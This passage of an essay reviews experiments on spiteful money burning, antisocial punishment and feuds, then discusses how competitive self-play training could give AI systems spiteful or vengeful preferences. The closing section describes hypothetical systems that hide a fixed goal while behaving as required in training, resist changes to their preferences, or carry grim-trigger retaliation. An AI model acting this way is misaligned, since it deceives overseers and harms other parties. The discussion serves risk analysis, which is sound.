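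The deciders did nearly the reverse of what inequality aversion predicts. They burned more often when ahead than when behind, and at least a third of them burned in some of the cases where they were far ahead. They also burned especially often when they and their partner had equal amounts. Of 103 deciders, 29 burned at (50, 50) but spared a partner who had 600, and only 4 did the opposite.

A wish to come first would explain why people burn a partner's payoff when both have 50, but not why people with 600 pay to destroy the whole payoff of a partner with 50, who has no chance of catching up. Either a wish to widen the gap or pleasure in harm would explain the second case.

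Other subjects faced the same choices, worded as whether to gain 10 and give the partner 50 instead of whether to pay 10 to destroy 50. A decider who refuses to move from (40, 0) to (50, 50) ends up with the same payoffs as one who pays to destroy at (50, 50). The overall rate of harmful choices was almost the same, at 25.2% with the destruction wording and 24.0% with the creation wording. But the pattern reversed, and deciders given the creation wording were more likely to harm partners who were ahead of them. The peak at equality also disappeared.

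A fixed preference over payoffs cannot produce this reversal, because the final payoffs are the same under both descriptions. Abbink and colleagues suggest that an offer to destroy makes people competitive, while an offer to create makes them think about fairness. They also point out that researchers developed theories of inequality aversion from games about sharing or creating money, where people behave roughly as those theories predict.

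A fixed spite weight also fits the individual choices badly, since it would make a person burn either every time or never. Among deciders who made all 14 choices about destroying, 38.6% never burned and nobody always did. The other 61.4% burned in some cases but not others, so their choices depended on the situation.

### The average across experiments

Karakostas and colleagues combined the results of 95 studies from 38 countries, with 24,086 participants. In each study, people could reduce someone else's income when doing so was not the most profitable choice. The studies had to report new data, pay subjects according to their decisions and avoid deceiving them. They also had to be in English and date from 2000 or later, but could be unpublished. Besides second-price auctions, Karakostas and colleagues excluded ultimatum games, which already had a meta-analysis, and experiments in which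 people could punish others but could not retaliate when punished, because it is hard to tell malice from an attempt to encourage cooperation in those experiments.

They searched for studies between August and November 2020. In July 2023 they checked only whether the working papers they had already found had since been published in journals. Their averages therefore leave out most of the recent work, including the experiment by Staněk and colleagues.

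Subjects destroyed money in about 30% of the decisions in which they could, and they destroyed about 20% of the maximum amount, which implies that those who chose to destroy typically destroyed about two thirds of what they could. Both figures vary greatly by type of game. In vendetta games, where two players take turns attacking each other, subjects attacked in 60% of decisions and destroyed 51% of the maximum. In social dilemmas with counter-punishment, where people can punish those who punished them, the figures were 14% and 6%. Even within each type, more than 70% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Karakostas and colleagues therefore think the figures for each type of game are more informative than the overall average.

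They also estimated how features of an experiment affect destruction, both in the whole collection and in 51 studies of money burning and joy of destruction. In the table, "more often" means that people chose to destroy in a larger share of decisions, and "more money" means that they destroyed a larger share of the maximum.

| Feature | All 95 studies | The 51 burning studies |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying has a price | No clear effect | Less often, but no less money |
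| Other participants can see the decision | Less often, by about 15 percentage points (weak evidence) | Less often |
| Fair procedure for setting incomes | Less often | Less often, by about 9 points |
| Victim is from another group | No clear effect | More money (some evidence) |
| Players meet only once | More money (weak evidence) | More often and more money |
| Field instead of laboratory | More often and more money, by about 15 points each | More often and more money |
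| Online instead of laboratory | More money, by about 13 points | More often and more money |

The effect of price is compatible with Zizzo and Oswald's finding that a higher price reduced the amount burned but not the share of burners, because the two results concern different comparisons. Zizzo and Oswald compared several positive prices, whereas Karakostas and colleagues could only compare free destruction with costly destruction, because the pricing schemes differed too much. Perhaps having to pay anything puts off people who are nearly indifferent, while those who remain are not very sensitive to the exact price.

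Being seen by the victim alone made no clear difference in either collection, which counts somewhat against the idea that people mainly fear the victim's opinion of them. Being seen by other participants did seem to matter, perhaps because people care more about their reputation with bystanders.

Inequality had no consistent effect either, although most theories predict that people will burn more when they are behind. Karakostas and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including differences between studies that their analysis did not capture. Another is that subjects expect advantaged partners to burn less, and burn less of those partners' money in return.

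Field and online experiments found more destruction than laboratory experiments, and published studies found less than unpublished ones, so the results do not suggest that laboratory settings or selective publication inflate estimates of destruction. The comparison between field and laboratory needs some care, however, because researchers often run burning games in places where they expect hostility. Jeon and Mago describe field experiments with refugees, people who had lived through civil war, and herders in dry parts of Namibia.

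In the Namibian experiment, by Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 40% of herders from areas with poor grazing paid to lower another person's payoff, compared with 23% from areas with better grazing. The two groups had similar political and cultural backgrounds. We would expect this difference if competition for local resources encourages harm, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

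Later studies help explain why the evidence on outsiders is mixed. Jeon and Mago conclude that strong identities such as ethnicity and political party encourage destruction, but arbitrary groups formed in a laboratory do not. Even strong identities may have this effect only when peers set an example. In eastern Slovakia, adolescents who had seen their peers behave destructively were more than twice as likely to copy them if the victim belonged to the Roma minority. Discrimination almost disappeared when peers were peaceful.

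In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues report that people are also more willing to harm others at their own cost when they decide in a group and so share responsibility for the harm. Jeon and Mago put the increase at roughly 4% to 13%, in experiments with more than 10,000 participants altogether. Destruction fell sharply when group members could observe one another's choices or had to justify them.

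### Telling the motives apart

People may pay to destroy a partner's money because they enjoy harming others, want to be ahead, fear the partner, dislike inequality, or are bored. Depending on their motive, they would respond differently to some change in the experiment.

#### Fear of the partner

A subject who burns only because she expects to be burned should stop when the partner cannot act. Jeon and Mago collect several experiments in which only one person could do harm, two of which also had a version in which both could:

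| Experiment | Both can harm | Only one can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan | 77.8% | 0% |
| Simunovic and colleagues | About half | 4% |
| Kessler and colleagues | – | 15.5% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | – | 11% |

The top two rows come from first-strike games, in which an attack also disables the opponent. Attacking is therefore a form of self-defence, so these games probably exaggerate how much fear contributes to ordinary burning. When Simunovic and colleagues also gave some subjects a purely defensive option, most of those who would have attacked chose that option instead.

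Asking subjects what they expect gives weaker evidence. In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 56% of burners in the hidden treatment and 86% in the open one expected their partners to burn. But people often assume that others are like themselves, so a spiteful subject may expect her partner to be spiteful too. Fear also did not account for everyone, since among the Namibian herders who did not expect to lose money, 22% in the poorer areas and 7% in the better ones still paid to burn.

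Staněk and colleagues avoided this problem by having students respond to each choice the partner might have made. Of the 26 students who burned in the standard game, 15 were reciprocal and 5 were spiteful.

#### Inequality

Equal endowments rule out inequality aversion only if subjects don't expect their partners to burn their money. A student who expects to lose half her money also expects to end up poorer than her partner, and may burn her partner's money to restore equality. Taking away the partner's power to burn also solves this problem. If people burn a passive partner's money when they already have at least as much as the partner, as in Rennes, their motive cannot be inequality aversion.

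Staněk and colleagues gave a passive partner more money than the subject, and only 6% of their students were inequality-averse. In Celse's experiment, far more people destroyed some of a richer partner's money. One difference is that Celse's subjects could choose how much to destroy, so they could narrow the gap without closing it.

How the inequality arises seems to matter more consistently than how large it is. Grosch and Rau had people work and then denied some of them pay under a discriminatory rule that ignored performance. Jeon and Mago report that these people destroyed more of their coworkers' money than people who went unpaid because of poor performance or an arbitrary draw. Nearly all of those denied pay by the discriminatory rule destroyed a lot, whether or not they disliked inequality in general. Their coworkers had not made the rule, so the destruction looks more like a protest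 than an attempt to punish whoever was responsible.

#### Getting ahead and doing harm

A wish to be ahead is much harder to separate from pleasure in harm, because at most prices burning another person's money satisfies both. The two motives can lead to different choices when each unit of harm costs the burner one unit, because both people then lose the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change. A relative-payoff maximiser has no reason to burn at that price, but someone who enjoys damage might.

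Jeon and Mago mention only one experiment in which people had to give up their own money to destroy other people's. In that experiment, by Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer, anyone who destroyed money lost the same amount as each other member of the group. Some subjects did destroy money, but almost nobody did when the instructions emphasised that the money belonged to the group as a whole. If subjects destroyed money mainly because they enjoyed harming others, that reminder should not have had such a large effect.

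#### Boredom and the wish to please

In a burning game, burning is often the only thing a subject can do, so she may burn because she is bored or because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. To prevent this, Abbink and Sadrieh made the destruction decision a small part of a longer task, and Staněk and colleagues ran a different experiment first. When Müller and colleagues gave subjects another activity alongside the burning game, destruction fell significantly, so boredom seems to explain part of the burning in at least some experiments.

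A wish to do something cannot explain all of the burning. As Karakostas and colleagues argue, it does not explain why the same offer produces more burning in one treatment than in another. In the Rennes experiment, one wording presented the choice as creating money, so doing something helped the partner. Bored subjects should have caused less harm under that wording, but the overall rate of harm was almost the same.

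The Rennes result doesn't rule out every form of compliance, however. Subjects who answer many similar questions may feel that they should vary their answers, and would then cause some harm under either wording. This would help explain why so many people burned sometimes and nobody burned every time, but not why their choices depended so clearly on who was ahead.

Vorlaufer tested whether people destroy others' money to please the experimenter by varying what the experimenter could see, with 480 participants in rural Namibia. Jeon and Mago report that 30% destroyed money when the experimenter could identify them but other participants could not. The share was 19% when the experimenter could not identify them either, and 16% when they had to tell the experimenter their decision in person. If people were trying to please the experimenter, the share should have been highest when they reported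 in person.

### How many people are spiteful

The average of 30% is a share of decisions. It would be the same whether 30% of people always burned or everybody burned 30% of the time. In Rennes, deciders burned in about a quarter of cases, but most burned at least once and none burned every time, so the average is a poor guide to how individuals behaved.

The average also depends on which experiments researchers chose to run. Many set out to study unfair pay, feuds or hostile groups, and a different set of treatments would give a different average. Much of what subjects did in vendetta games may have been retaliation, so the 60% there does not mean that twice as many of them were spiteful.

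The burning rate is usually higher than the share of people who are unconditionally spiteful. Only 5 of the 26 students who burned in the standard game run by Staněk and colleagues also burned in every other situation. The rate can also be far lower than the share of people who would do harm under some conditions. In the same experiment, about 135 students were willing to burn in retaliation, but only 15 of them burned in the standard game, presumably because most expected their partners to be peaceful. If they had expected an attack, the burning rate could have been several times higher even with the same preferences.

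Estimates of how many people harm a stranger who poses no threat, has done nothing wrong and has no more than they do range from almost nobody to more than a quarter. Staněk and colleagues found 1.7%, counting only students who burned every time. Other one-sided experiments found up to 15.5%, but one cannot tell from a single choice whether the motive was spite or boredom. In Rennes, at least 28% of deciders paid to burn a passive partner's payoff when both had the same amount. The share of people with a stable spiteful preference is probably near the low end, since so few burn consistently. It could be somewhat higher than 1.7%, because some people who would enjoy burning may be too ashamed to do it.

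Some people who burn others' payoffs are generous in other settings. Of the Namibian herders who burned, 16% also gave more than the median amount to a common fund. Jeon and Mago cite the suggestion that some people like to influence what happens to others, for better or worse, which would explain why the same person can be generous in one game and destructive in another.

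## Whether spiteful punishment deters or starts feuds

Paying to harm someone can be worthwhile if people behave better afterwards, but the victim may retaliate. Experimenters have measured both effects, mostly by comparing similar games with and without the option to punish.

### Offers with and without rejection

In the dictator game, one person divides some money and the other has to accept the division. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis found that dictators give about 28% on average and about 36% give nothing. In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the offer. A 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found that proposers offer about 40% and responders reject about 16% of offers. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues compared the two games directly in 1994 and also found lower offers when the responder could not reject them.

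The power to reject helps responders, but rejections destroy more than responders gain. With 10 units to divide, a dictator's partner gets 2.8 on average. A responder gets 0.6 to 1.2 more than that, or between 3.4 and 4, depending on how small the rejected offers are. Rejections destroy 1.6 units.

Not every rejection expresses a wish to harm the proposer. In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share while the proposer keeps his. She should accept anything above zero whether she is spiteful or inequality-averse, because rejecting hurts only herself and leaves her further behind. Yet Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues reported in 2009 that 30–40% of responders rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. The rate in the impunity game was about the same when the proposer would never find out about the rejection.

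Roughly half of the people who reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game might do so even if rejecting didn't reduce the proposer's payoff, perhaps out of pride or anger. The others seem to reject only when it does. They may be more than half, since Bolton and Zwick found hardly any rejections in 1995 in an impunity game, where the proposer keeps their share even if the offer is rejected.

### Punishment in groups

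The sum in an ultimatum game is fixed, so rejection can only redistribute or destroy it. In a public-goods game, punishment can also increase the total. In the standard version, four people get 20 tokens each and decide how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6. Everyone ends up with 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 32 if everybody contributes everything. If a free rider contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, she ends up with 44 and they end up with 24 each.

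Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added a second stage to a public goods game, in which members saw one another's contributions and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, reports their results for groups whose membership changed every round. People contributed 3.7 tokens on average without punishment and 11.5 with it. By the last round, the average was 1.9 without punishment and about 12 with it.

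This increase in contributions was worth about 4.7 tokens per person per round, before subtracting the costs of punishment. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round, or about 2.7 tokens at the average contribution, and cost the punisher at least 1 token. About 1.3 punishment points per person per round would therefore have cancelled the gain. Fehr and Gächter found that punishment lowered earnings in the early rounds and raised them towards the end.

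Many later experiments use a simpler rule, in which a punisher pays 1 token to take 3 from the target. Spending 4 tokens then removes the 12 that a free rider gains by contributing nothing, and destroys 16 tokens in total. If the free rider contributes everything from then on, the group gains 12 tokens per round, which more than makes up the loss after two rounds. Punishment in the last round of a game destroys tokens that no later contributions can make up.

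#### Ten rounds and fifty

In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested whether punishment raises earnings in longer games. The 207 participants played in fixed groups of three and knew in advance whether they would play 10 or 50 rounds. Each token contributed paid 0.5 to every member of the group. In the table below, the changes in contributions and earnings come from *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008), and the other two rows follow from the rules of the game.

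| Effect of punishment, in tokens per person per round | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Change in contributions | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Value of that change to each person | +1.8 | +4.8 |
| Change in earnings | −4.7 | About +3 |
| Implied cost of punishment | 6.5 | About 1.8 |

Even in their first ten rounds, groups in the fifty-round games contributed more and punished less than groups that knew they had only ten. The benefit therefore came partly from people expecting to stay together. Earnings dropped sharply in the final round, when some people free-rode and others punished without fear of the consequences.

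People also respond to punishment they have not yet seen. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, some groups did not learn who had lost money to punishment until the session was over. They went on contributing, probably because they correctly expected others to punish free riders. People in these groups still paid to punish, even though nobody could learn from the punishment during the game.

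### Punishing people who cooperate

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-person game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. A punisher paid 1 token to remove 3 from another player, and nobody learned who had punished them.

Some participants punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. The table gives average contributions out of 20 in nine of the cities, starting with the city that had the least antisocial punishment.

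| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Participants punished free riders to a fairly similar extent in all 16 cities, but antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, varied greatly. In some cities it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities. In the other five it made no significant difference to contributions, but each punishment point still destroyed 4 tokens.

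Antisocial punishment also seems to weaken the effect of punishing free riders. In cities with more of it, people who had contributed too little increased their contributions less after being punished. One likely reason is that contributing more would not have protected them from punishment.

Revenge explains some of this behaviour. People who lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities and weaker in two others. They could not know who had punished them, but they had most reason to suspect high contributors. Relative-payoff preferences could be another cause. At this price, anyone with a spite weight above 1/3 gains by punishing everybody, regardless of how much each person contributed. A few punishers may have been trying to help the group by pushing moderate contributors to give more. Consistent with this, the highest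 contributors received less antisocial punishment than moderate ones in most of the cities.

It is harder to say how much antisocial punishment reduces cooperation. The cities with the most of it also had low contributions in the first round, before any punishment, so mistrust might cause both. Herrmann and colleagues partly address this by comparing groups with the same first-round contributions. Each extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with about 2.2 fewer tokens contributed in later rounds, or 1.3 fewer when they also accounted for differences between cities.

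Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal punishment works best alongside good courts and police, rather than as a substitute for them. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across a small number of countries, most represented by students in a single city.

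### Retaliation and feuds

Anonymity protected the punishers in these experiments. Nikiforakis removed that protection by adding a third stage, in which people learned who had punished them and could pay to punish them back. Only people who had just been punished could act in this stage, and the round then ended. He also changed the players' identification numbers every round so that nobody could build up a reputation.

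In the 2004 draft, people whose groups changed every round retaliated against about a quarter of the 136 punishments. Contributions rose from 4.0 to 6.8 tokens in one session and from 3.2 to 5.8 in another, but fell from 3.6 to 2.5 in a third, where four people never contributed. These figures imply that the average rose from about 3.6 to 5.0, although the draft gives the second average as 3.8. Either way, the increase is small compared with the one Fehr and Gächter found.

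Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, reports that the threat of retaliation made cooperators less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did with no punishment.

In *Vendettas*, Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014) studied feuds between two people with no common project to protect. Each player starts with some chance of winning a prize. They take turns, and the player whose turn it is can steal part of the other's chance, but gains less than the victim loses. The game ends when two turns in a row pass without a theft, or when neither player can steal any more. Suppose both start with a 40% chance, and each theft takes 10 percentage points from the victim but gives the thief only 5. After one theft and one reprisal, both are down to 35%.

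Karakostas and colleagues explain that, in equilibrium, players who start out equal should not steal back, whether they are selfish, altruistic, reciprocal or averse to inequality. In the experiment, feuds led to the worst possible outcome in two thirds of cases. Large losses occurred even when stealing brought no immediate gain. Both players could see that a theft might provoke a reprisal, but the prospect of revenge usually failed to prevent feuds.

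Feuds can also develop in public-goods games if players can keep punishing one another over several stages. Karakostas and colleagues say that the later stages closely resemble vendettas and that anger, revenge or nastiness appears to drive them. Nikiforakis allowed only one reprisal per round, so his results may understate how much a feud can destroy.

### How people calibrate revenge

Deterrence is a natural explanation for why people are vengeful, but it is worse at predicting how they take revenge. A 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, as summarised by Macé and colleagues, found that people do not consciously consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge. They sometimes take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. Macé and colleagues conclude that, if these findings are robust, either vengefulness has spread beyond situations where it deters, or it exists partly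 for other reasons.

Several of the experiments above suggest that people are not thinking about deterrence when they punish. Responders rejected unfair offers even when the proposer would never hear about it, and people in the 50-round games still punished free riders in the last round. Martin Sefton attributes this to emotion in *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a press release from the University of Nottingham. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had teams of three discuss their decisions, analysed the discussions, and found that punishment and retaliation were mainly emotional responses.

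A disposition can deter people even if its holder never thinks about deterrence. A shopkeeper with a violent temper has less trouble with thieves, whatever he is thinking when he chases them. Like the spiteful responder, he has a commitment advantage because he would chase them even when it was not worth it.

This reply accounts for the missing calculation and makes some apparent mistakes less surprising. Outside laboratories, people seldom know that they won't meet someone again, so a temper that suits ordinary life can lead them to punish in the announced final round of an experiment, when punishment can no longer deter. The vendetta game is harder to explain this way. Once several reprisals have failed to stop the other player, another is unlikely to succeed, so people with a disposition well designed for deterrence would presumably stop sooner.

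People roughly match the harm they inflict to the offence. In Nikiforakis's draft, about 55% of those who retaliated returned exactly as many points as they had received, and only 13% returned more. In Boston, participants spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing someone who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens punishing someone who had contributed 11 to 20 less.

Those punishments were proportionate, but more than two and a half times what was needed to make free riding unprofitable. If all three other members punished at the average rate, the smaller offender would lose about 8.6 tokens and the larger one about 24.7. Taking the middle of each range, the offenders had saved only about 3.3 and 9.3 tokens by contributing less. Some margin is useful when people are unsure whether they will be punished, but these averages already include the members who didn't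 punish.

### When punishment pays

The largest recent reassessment is by Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size and number of rounds, and tested 360 combinations with 7,100 people online. They measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what people earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything.

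In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had, but earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be due to chance. These averages combine very different results. In the second wave, punishment reduced earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of rules and increased them from 0.63 to 0.81 under another. People in these experiments contributed a lot even without punishment, so punishment had less room to help than in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

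These effects are hard to predict. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of the second wave, and both groups' average forecasts were barely more accurate than always guessing the first wave's average. A statistical model fitted to the first wave did better than any of the forecasters.

Whether group members could talk to each other was the most important feature in the model, by a factor of more than three. Talking may help people agree on what they expect of one another and who deserves punishment. Longer games made punishment more effective only when people could talk, which qualifies the 2008 result about repeated contact. However, the two experiments differ in many ways, and none of the games run by Alsobay and colleagues lasted more than 30 rounds. Repeated contact probably helps by giving a group time to settle on a norm, although some groups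 never settle on one.

Punishment also needs accurate information about who deserves it. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) ran long games in which people sometimes received inaccurate information about one another's contributions. Ordinary punishment then reduced earnings significantly, even in the long run. If a generous member can look like a free rider, some punishment falls on the wrong person, who has good reason to feel wronged.

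Even in a long game, punishment may not raise earnings if the people punished can retaliate. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that the earlier evidence for long-run gains came from games without retaliation. In their 30-round experiment, punishment raised earnings when nobody could retaliate, but they found no such gain when people could. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, however, reports that retaliation did not reduce cooperation in groups whose members kept the same identification throughout, and that contributions and earnings were higher whenever members could communicate.

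The evidence that punishment should be proportionate is weaker. When Ambrus and Greiner gave people accurate information, harsher punishment led to higher contributions and higher earnings. When the information was inaccurate, very harsh punishment left earnings about the same as no punishment, while ordinary punishment lowered them. Alsobay and colleagues found that the damage done per token spent on punishment hardly affected their model's predictions, though they say this may be a flaw in the model.

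The main argument for proportionate punishment is that it gives people a reason to limit the harm they do. In the four-person game, someone who will lose 12 tokens for keeping any amount might as well keep all 20. If she instead loses slightly more than 0.6 tokens for each token she keeps, each one leaves her worse off. A small mistake also gets a small punishment, which is less likely to start a feud.

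## How competitive training could make AI systems spiteful, and what that would do to conflict

Training reinforces any disposition that raises an AI system's score. Macé and colleagues argue that spite could be one such disposition, even if no developer wants it. They apply the evolutionary models of spite to machine learning and add some ways a system could become spiteful that have little to do with competition.

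### The argument and its premises

Macé and colleagues assume that advanced AI systems will have preferences, meaning aims that they pursue across many situations. They expect these preferences to outlast other features of a system's behaviour, because an agent usually has reason to resist changes to its preferences. They claim that some ordinary training methods favour a preference for others' losses, and that systems with this preference are more likely to fight one another or do deliberate harm.

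The last premise is that developers can make spite less likely even if they fail at alignment, that is, at getting a system to want what they intend. Macé and colleagues single spite out for this reason. If developers could choose a system's aims precisely, they would need no special measures against spite, but even without that control they might be able to avoid some of the worst aims.

Whether competitive training could make an AI system spiteful depends on how the system's aims form, and Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. In one, early training matters a great deal. The system picks up rough motives that earn it reward, and these later harden into a fixed goal. By then it understands its training well enough to behave as required while keeping that goal. Developers would have to predict both which motives a training environment produces and what goal those motives turn into.

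In the other, the order of events hardly matters, and the result depends only on what the training rewards and what the system learns most easily. Making training less adversarial would then help if the system adopts something like the training objective as its own aim, but not if it has some unrelated goal and earns reward only as a means to it. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned system, but they think current knowledge doesn't rule it out and some of the measures may require few resources.

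### Four routes to a spiteful preference

The first route is commitment. If others believe that a system will bear heavy losses in a fight, they may give way to it, and training then reinforces the spite that made them do so. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and driving straight is a strategic substitute, like output in the two-firm market. Macé and colleagues suggest that training on many such games could produce generalised spite. This is the reasoning of the indirect evolutionary approach, with the training score in place of the number of offspring.

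Spite can also directly help an agent win, even if the other agents never notice it or change their behaviour. If developers keep whichever agent in a group scores highest, an agent can succeed by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own. If agents train in teams and developers compare the teams' results, the same pressure could produce spite towards agents outside the team.

A third source is human behaviour. Language models learn largely by imitating text that people wrote, and developers often train them further on people's demonstrations and judgments. If a demonstrator retaliates even when it hurts her, a system that imitates her has to retaliate too, and it could learn to do so by coming to want revenge. Macé and colleagues also mention people's concern for honour and the "fixed-pie error", negotiators' habit of overestimating how much their interests conflict. Since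 far more students in the burning experiment retaliated than burned unconditionally, imitation seems more likely to produce vengefulness than a wish to harm everybody.

Finally, a system may generalize wrongly from its training. Suppose two systems learn to cooperate because each would respond to a single betrayal by never cooperating again, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. As long as neither betrays the other, the threat is never carried out, so training never makes it milder. After release, one misunderstanding could trigger it. Macé and colleagues see a human parallel in the belief that sinners deserve eternal torment, which nobody would have predicted from the evolutionary pressures behind revenge.

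Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, list selection pressures as one of seven factors that can lead to failures between AI systems. They treat undesirable dispositions that come from competition as a separate problem from those that come from human data. Jesse Clifton contributed to both works, so the report is not independent support for the argument. Hammond and colleagues consider multi-agent risks understudied in general, and they call for research on the effects of training and for simulations of selection pressures.

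### Language models that train against themselves

Macé and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their concern would grow or shrink with evidence about whether developers were likely to use training that selects for spite. Few researchers had trained language models by having them compete in games at the time, but several have since.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tried to improve a language model's reasoning through self-play, in which a system trains by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. The model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. Rewards came only at the end of a game, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so the two sides' rewards always summed to zero. The average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from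 34.0% to 44.5%, although its game training included no such questions.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply many more games by having a language model write them inside fixed templates. Automatic checks rejected those that did not work, which left 26 new games. Small models learned first from records of a larger model playing against itself, then by playing against themselves. On a different set of 13 tests, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after the first stage and to 64.9% after the second. With the amount of training data held fixed, models trained on 23 kinds of game did better than those trained on four, so developers have a reason to add more kinds.

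Both teams measured reasoning and how often the models won, but neither tested whether the models had become more willing to lower someone else's payoff outside the games. Liu and colleagues found that competitive skills carry over to new games. A model trained only on Simple Negotiation beat models trained on the other two games in 55.8% of their games of Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to mislead the other. But a model could have the ability to mislead an opponent when the rules call for it without being inclined to mislead anyone elsewhere.

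### When competition rewards harm

Much of the relative scoring in machine learning gives a system no reason to harm anyone. As Li and colleagues describe, developers who train a language model on a problem usually have it write several answers and compare each answer's reward with the average of the others. If one answer earns 1 and the others average 0.4, training reinforces that answer in proportion to the 0.6 difference. This resembles a relative-payoff preference, except that no answer can reduce another's reward, so the only way to beat the average is to solve the problem. Similarly, when a developer tests ten models separately and keeps the best, no model can lower another's score.

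Harm can pay once the agents are able to affect one another, and it pays more when there are few of them, as in small populations. But even a two-player game may not favour spite over selfishness. When payoffs always sum to zero, the other side's payoff is the negative of one's own, so the utility of an agent with spite weight s becomes

own payoff + s × own payoff = (1 + s) × own payoff

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change which outcome is best. A selfish agent, a spiteful agent and an agent with some goodwill (s = −0.5, for example) therefore all want the same results in a game of poker. An observer can learn nothing about s from their play, and the reward cannot favour one value of s over another.

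Macé and colleagues are right that minimising the other side's payoff is a perfect proxy for winning a zero-sum game, but so is maximising one's own. Zero-sum training therefore allows spite but does not select for it. Which motive a system acquires depends on what it learns most easily and on the rest of its training.

Trading games are different, because both traders can gain. In the four new trading games that Li and colleagues created, the winner is whichever player's goods grow more in value. A player might face these possibilities:

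| Result | Own growth | Other's growth | Reward if own growth counts | Reward if the larger growth wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade that favours the other | 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Trade that favours oneself | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

If these are the only trades on offer, a player who wants valuable goods accepts either, but a player who wants to win refuses the one that favours the other player, giving up a gain of 2 to deny them a gain of 4. If both players want to win and know what the goods are worth to each other, one of them will reject any trade with unequal gains, and they waste the whole surplus.

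Li and colleagues included a trading game only if simple programs that maximised their own holdings made at least one trade for every two games. The games therefore contain gains from trade, but the zero-sum reward doesn't count them. The same is true of Simple Negotiation. These games put much more direct pressure on a system to treat others' gains as its own losses than noughts and crosses does.

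Still, a model might learn only that the player with the larger growth wins this game. It reads the rules before it plays, so it can follow them without any general dislike of others' gains. It also cannot see how much the other player values each good, which makes it hard to work out how to hurt that player. And a player who is certain to win gains nothing from doing more damage, so the reward favours wanting to come first rather than enjoying harm.

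### Commitment and the cost of complexity

Spite can serve as a commitment only in games like Chicken, where a crash hurts both drivers, because a threat to fight is a threat to make both sides worse off. That threat is impossible in a purely zero-sum game, where any outcome that is worse for one side is better for the other.

Deterrence also requires opponents who can recognise spite, as Macé and colleagues accept. In self-play, an opponent cannot observe a system's aims, but it can learn how the system behaves over thousands of games. In the game of Chicken, for example, such an opponent would learn to swerve against a system that always drives straight.

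This is less likely when one model plays both sides, as in Liu and colleagues' training. Any change that makes the model more stubborn also makes its opponent more stubborn, so neither swerves and both lose. Training should therefore discourage stubbornness, unless the model learns to be stubborn in one role and give way in the other. Liu and colleagues tell the model which role it is playing, so it could learn to do this, but that would be a convention about roles rather than a general preference for harm.

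A spiteful preference may be more complex than a selfish one, because a spiteful system has to work out what others want as well as what they will do. In a single familiar game, a fixed habit is simpler than either preference. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (2022) considers the effect of such complexity. If training favours simple solutions, complexity counts against spite. That could change when a system trains on hundreds of different games, because one general motive may then be simpler than a separate habit for each.

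Macé and colleagues suggest that a desire to punish wrongdoers may be easier to learn than a strategy of calculating which punishments are worthwhile. Complexity is therefore a better reason to doubt that training would produce generalised spite than to doubt that it would produce vengefulness.

### What varied opponents do

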